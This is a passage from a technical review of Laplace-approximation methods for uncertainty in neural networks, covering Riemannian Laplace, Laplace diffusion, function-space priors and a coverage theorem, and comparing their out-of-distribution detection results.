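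Zhdanov and colleagues blame the shape of the curvature, which has a few very large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. They think this shape fits the features badly when classes are easy to tell apart. To test this, they trained a network on five dissimilar classes from CIFAR-100, such as flowers and insects, and replaced them one at a time with kinds of tree. Identity curvature detected outliers better than the standard approximation at first, but worse by the time all five classes were trees.

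They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights in a flat part of the loss surface. Standard last-layer Laplace then scored 0.919 on near outliers and 0.939 on far ones, better than identity curvature did on the ordinary network. The comparison doesn't include a network trained the same way but without Laplace, so the training may account for the whole improvement.

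Setting up the method took only 0.02 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about 19 seconds for the standard versions, though that figure can hardly include the curvature fit used to choose α. Prediction took about as long as with the empirical Fisher. Zhdanov and colleagues report AUROC and calibration on familiar images but not confidence on outliers, so it remains unclear whether the method makes a network less overconfident on outliers.

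### Posteriors that follow the loss surface

A draw from the Laplace Gaussian can land where the training loss is very high. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, use each draw as a starting velocity instead of a destination. The weights start at ŵ and travel along the loss surface for one unit of time, following

c″ = −∇L · (c′ᵀ ∇²L c′) / (1 + ‖∇L‖²)

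where c is the current set of weights, c′ its velocity and L the training loss. When the path begins to climb, the right-hand side turns it back downhill.

With a single weight, the path's length along the graph of the loss L equals the length of the draw. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 and the draw is 0.1, which is one standard deviation. Much of the path's length goes into climbing, so the weight ends up only 0.042 from the centre. Where the loss is flat, the same draw moves the weight by the full 0.1.

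The correction therefore acts mainly where the data constrain the weights. In directions that the data don't determine, the spread still comes from the Gaussian, and α sets its width. The example also shows that the correction makes the result too narrow when the loss is exactly quadratic, because the Gaussian is then already the true posterior and the correction shortens its draws.

Bergamin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 handwritten digits and chose α by evidence maximisation. These are the AUROC scores:

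| Outliers | Plain network | Laplace, sampled | Laplace, linearised | Riemannian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.777 | 0.681 | 0.854 | 0.917 |
| Letters | 0.851 | 0.768 | 0.888 | 0.917 |
| Japanese characters | 0.877 | 0.813 | 0.921 | 0.953 |

These gains are much larger than those from identity curvature, but the task was far easier. Evidence maximisation did not help the linearised version, which scored slightly higher on all three outlier sets before tuning (0.876, 0.897 and 0.930). In a two-dimensional example with five classes, tuning α made the Riemannian version more confident far from the data.

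The ranking also depends on the task. For a network trained on clothing pictures, with α untuned, linearised Laplace scored 0.937 on digits and 0.907 on letters, while the Riemannian version scored 0.895 and 0.794. Bergamin and colleagues report that the Riemannian version performed better once they had tuned α.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Each draw requires a numerical solver, and each solver step requires the gradient of the loss and a product with its second derivative. The computation grows with the number of training examples, and larger networks need more steps. For this reason, Bergamin and colleagues kept their network to two convolutional layers with four channels each. They used 25 draws per prediction. Estimating the loss from 1,000 examples at a time reduces the computation per step, but it usually made the digit results a little worse.

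Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, start from a different fault, the one that Pal and Rai later measured by rescaling ReLU networks without changing their predictions. Roy and colleagues replace the single Gaussian draw with a random walk, known as Laplace diffusion. A step of duration Δt is roughly

Δw = √Δt · (H(w) + αI)^(−1/2) ε

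where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The important detail is that H is the curvature at the current weights, so the walk takes small steps in whichever directions currently change the predictions most. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the walk would end in the ordinary Laplace Gaussian. That is the case for a linearised network, which explains why linearising avoids the severe underfitting of sampled predictions.

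The αI term keeps the steps finite in flat directions, but it also spoils exact invariance, and it leaves the user with an α to choose. Laplace diffusion improved AUROC a great deal on small grey images and hardly at all on photographs:

| Trained on → tested on | Laplace, linearised | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Digits → clothing | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Digits → letters | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Digits → Japanese characters | 0.79 | 0.93 |
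| Clothing → digits | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, diffusion raised accuracy from 86.3% to 90.5% while mean confidence stayed at about 95%, so much of the benefit there came from better predictions rather than lower confidence. Each diffusion step also requires computing the curvature at a new set of weights, whereas an ordinary Laplace approximation computes it once.

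### Priors on functions

Every posterior so far starts from a prior that treats all weights alike. Few people have opinions about individual weights, but many could say what they expect of the function, for example that it varies smoothly or repeats every 24 hours. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin and Pförtner, 2024) lets the user state such expectations as a Gaussian process, a prior over functions defined by a kernel k(x, x′) that gives the covariance of the function's values at two inputs. The method adds this prior to the training objective, linearises the network and then fits the Laplace approximation, using linear algebra that never stores the largest matrices. The user has to train the network with the new objective, so the method can no longer be added to a finished network.

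Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe argued in 2021 that the prior over functions is what decides whether a Bayesian network can detect outliers at all. Gaussian processes make the argument easy to check, because inference is exact. After observing the function at one input x with noise variance s², the variance at a new input x* is

k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x)² / (k(x, x) + s²)

If k(x, x) = 1 and s² = 0.01, about 1% of the prior variance is left at x. Suppose the kernel falls off with distance, for instance k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance in units of the length of x. Then the covariance between x and x* = 10x is practically zero, and the variance at x* is practically equal to the prior variance.

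The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network without bias terms depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Moving from x to 10x multiplies the covariance with x by 10 and the prior variance by 100, so the posterior variance is again 1% of the prior variance. The prediction and its standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the network is as confident at 10x as at x, even though the calculation involves no approximation.

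Riemannian Laplace and Laplace diffusion cannot solve this problem, because they only try to get closer to the true posterior.

A distance-based kernel does not fully solve the problem either. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing, so a prior that makes the network uncertain everywhere away from the training images also makes it uncertain about new photographs of familiar objects, such as cats. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suspect a trade-off between generalising well and detecting outliers. The infinite-feature extension has a version of the same trade-off.

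In practice, a computer can compare a network with a Gaussian process only at finitely many inputs, which somebody has to choose. If they all resemble the training data, the prior may have little effect on outliers. D'Angelo and Henning raised this objection to earlier attempts to build function-space properties into a prior on the weights. Choosing inputs at which the function should be uncertain is similar to choosing outliers, although these inputs need no labels and a program could generate them.

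### Directions that the training data never reach

A theorem from another field suggests that no criterion computed from the training data alone can guarantee finding the right uncertainty in undetermined directions.

In an inverse problem, researchers reconstruct an unknown x, such as the rock layers under a seabed, from measurements y = Ax + noise. Some changes to x don't affect Ax, so the measurements can't reveal them. In *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence*, Siahkoohi and Alemohammad (2026) studied priors trained on an archive of older reconstructions. They proved that if the archive holds posterior samples, the new prior keeps the old method's assumption about these changes, however many measurements went into the archive. If the archive holds only the best reconstruction for each measurement, the new prior's uncertainty about these changes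 falls to zero.

They also proved that no rule based on the measurements and the archive can guarantee any coverage for a blind quantity if its intervals have finite expected length. Two populations of unknowns that differ only in blind directions produce the same distribution of measurements, so any rule produces the same distribution of intervals for both. If the unknowns in one population vary widely enough in a blind direction, those intervals will almost always miss the true value.

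For a correctly centred Gaussian, they give the actual coverage of an interval that should contain the truth 95% of the time:

2Φ(1.96 · s_prior / s_true) − 1

Here s_prior and s_true are the assumed and true standard deviations. Coverage is 67% if s_prior is half of s_true, and 16% if it is a tenth.

A linearised network has the same structure. The weights are the unknown, the labels are the measurements, and the Jacobians of the training inputs form the matrix A. The blind directions are those the training data leave undetermined, and the posterior variance there is 1/α, as in the prior. The evidence, cross-validation and the conditional marginal likelihood all use the training data, which would look the same whatever distribution the weight components in those directions came from.

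For layer B, evidence maximisation gives the undetermined weight a standard deviation of 0.31, but only because all the weights share one α. If 0.31 is the true standard deviation of weights like this one, 98.4% is the right confidence on plain noise. If the true value is 3, the right confidence is 65%, and the 95% interval based on 0.31 contains the weight's true value only 16% of the time.

The analogy has limits:

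- Siahkoohi and Alemohammad assume a known operator. A network learns its features, so its Jacobians change during training, and the comparison fits a last layer with fixed features much better than a whole network.
- Real curvature is often tiny but not zero, and then the labels do carry a little information. In the seismic and groundwater experiments, coverage suffered less in weakly measured directions than in exactly blind ones.
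- The theorem allows the truth to vary without limit. Someone with good reason to believe that a weight or a function stays within certain bounds can have a finite interval.
- A classifier always has a safe answer available, which is to give every class the same probability. This is the counterpart of an infinitely wide interval, and it is only useful if the network can confine it to outliers.

The theorem thus rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a shared α usually gives bad results. The assumption may be about right for some networks and outliers.

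The training data can also be used more modestly. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad point out that one can identify the blind directions from the operator alone. Similarly, one can identify the undetermined directions of weight space from the training inputs, and so calculate how much of the logit's variance the prior supplies for any new input. In layer B at α = 10.1, the prior supplies 6% of the variance for the familiar input and 87% for plain noise. A user could therefore flag the noise without needing any outliers, even though the network is 98.4% confident about it.

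The ranking from such a score also does not depend on α if the posterior has zero variance in the determined directions and equal variance in all the others, because changing α then multiplies every input's variance by the same constant. Tests of a memory-saving version gave uneven results, so outliers evidently do not always stand out in the directions that training left undetermined. With a CIFAR-10 network, the score separated house numbers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a low-rank linearised Laplace approximation using the same memory, but it reached only 0.54 on CIFAR-100 images. With a digit network shown clothing, it reached 0.26, far worse than chance, while an ensemble reached 0.94.

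To get intervals with guaranteed coverage, Siahkoohi and Alemohammad add a few reference cases with known true values. They measure how far each true value lies from the prior's prediction and widen the interval until it would have covered enough of them. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 references, and the guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong. But the references must come from the same source as the cases the interval will be used on. For a network, that means labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. Noise images cannot replace them, and an input that belongs to none of the classes has no true label to cover.
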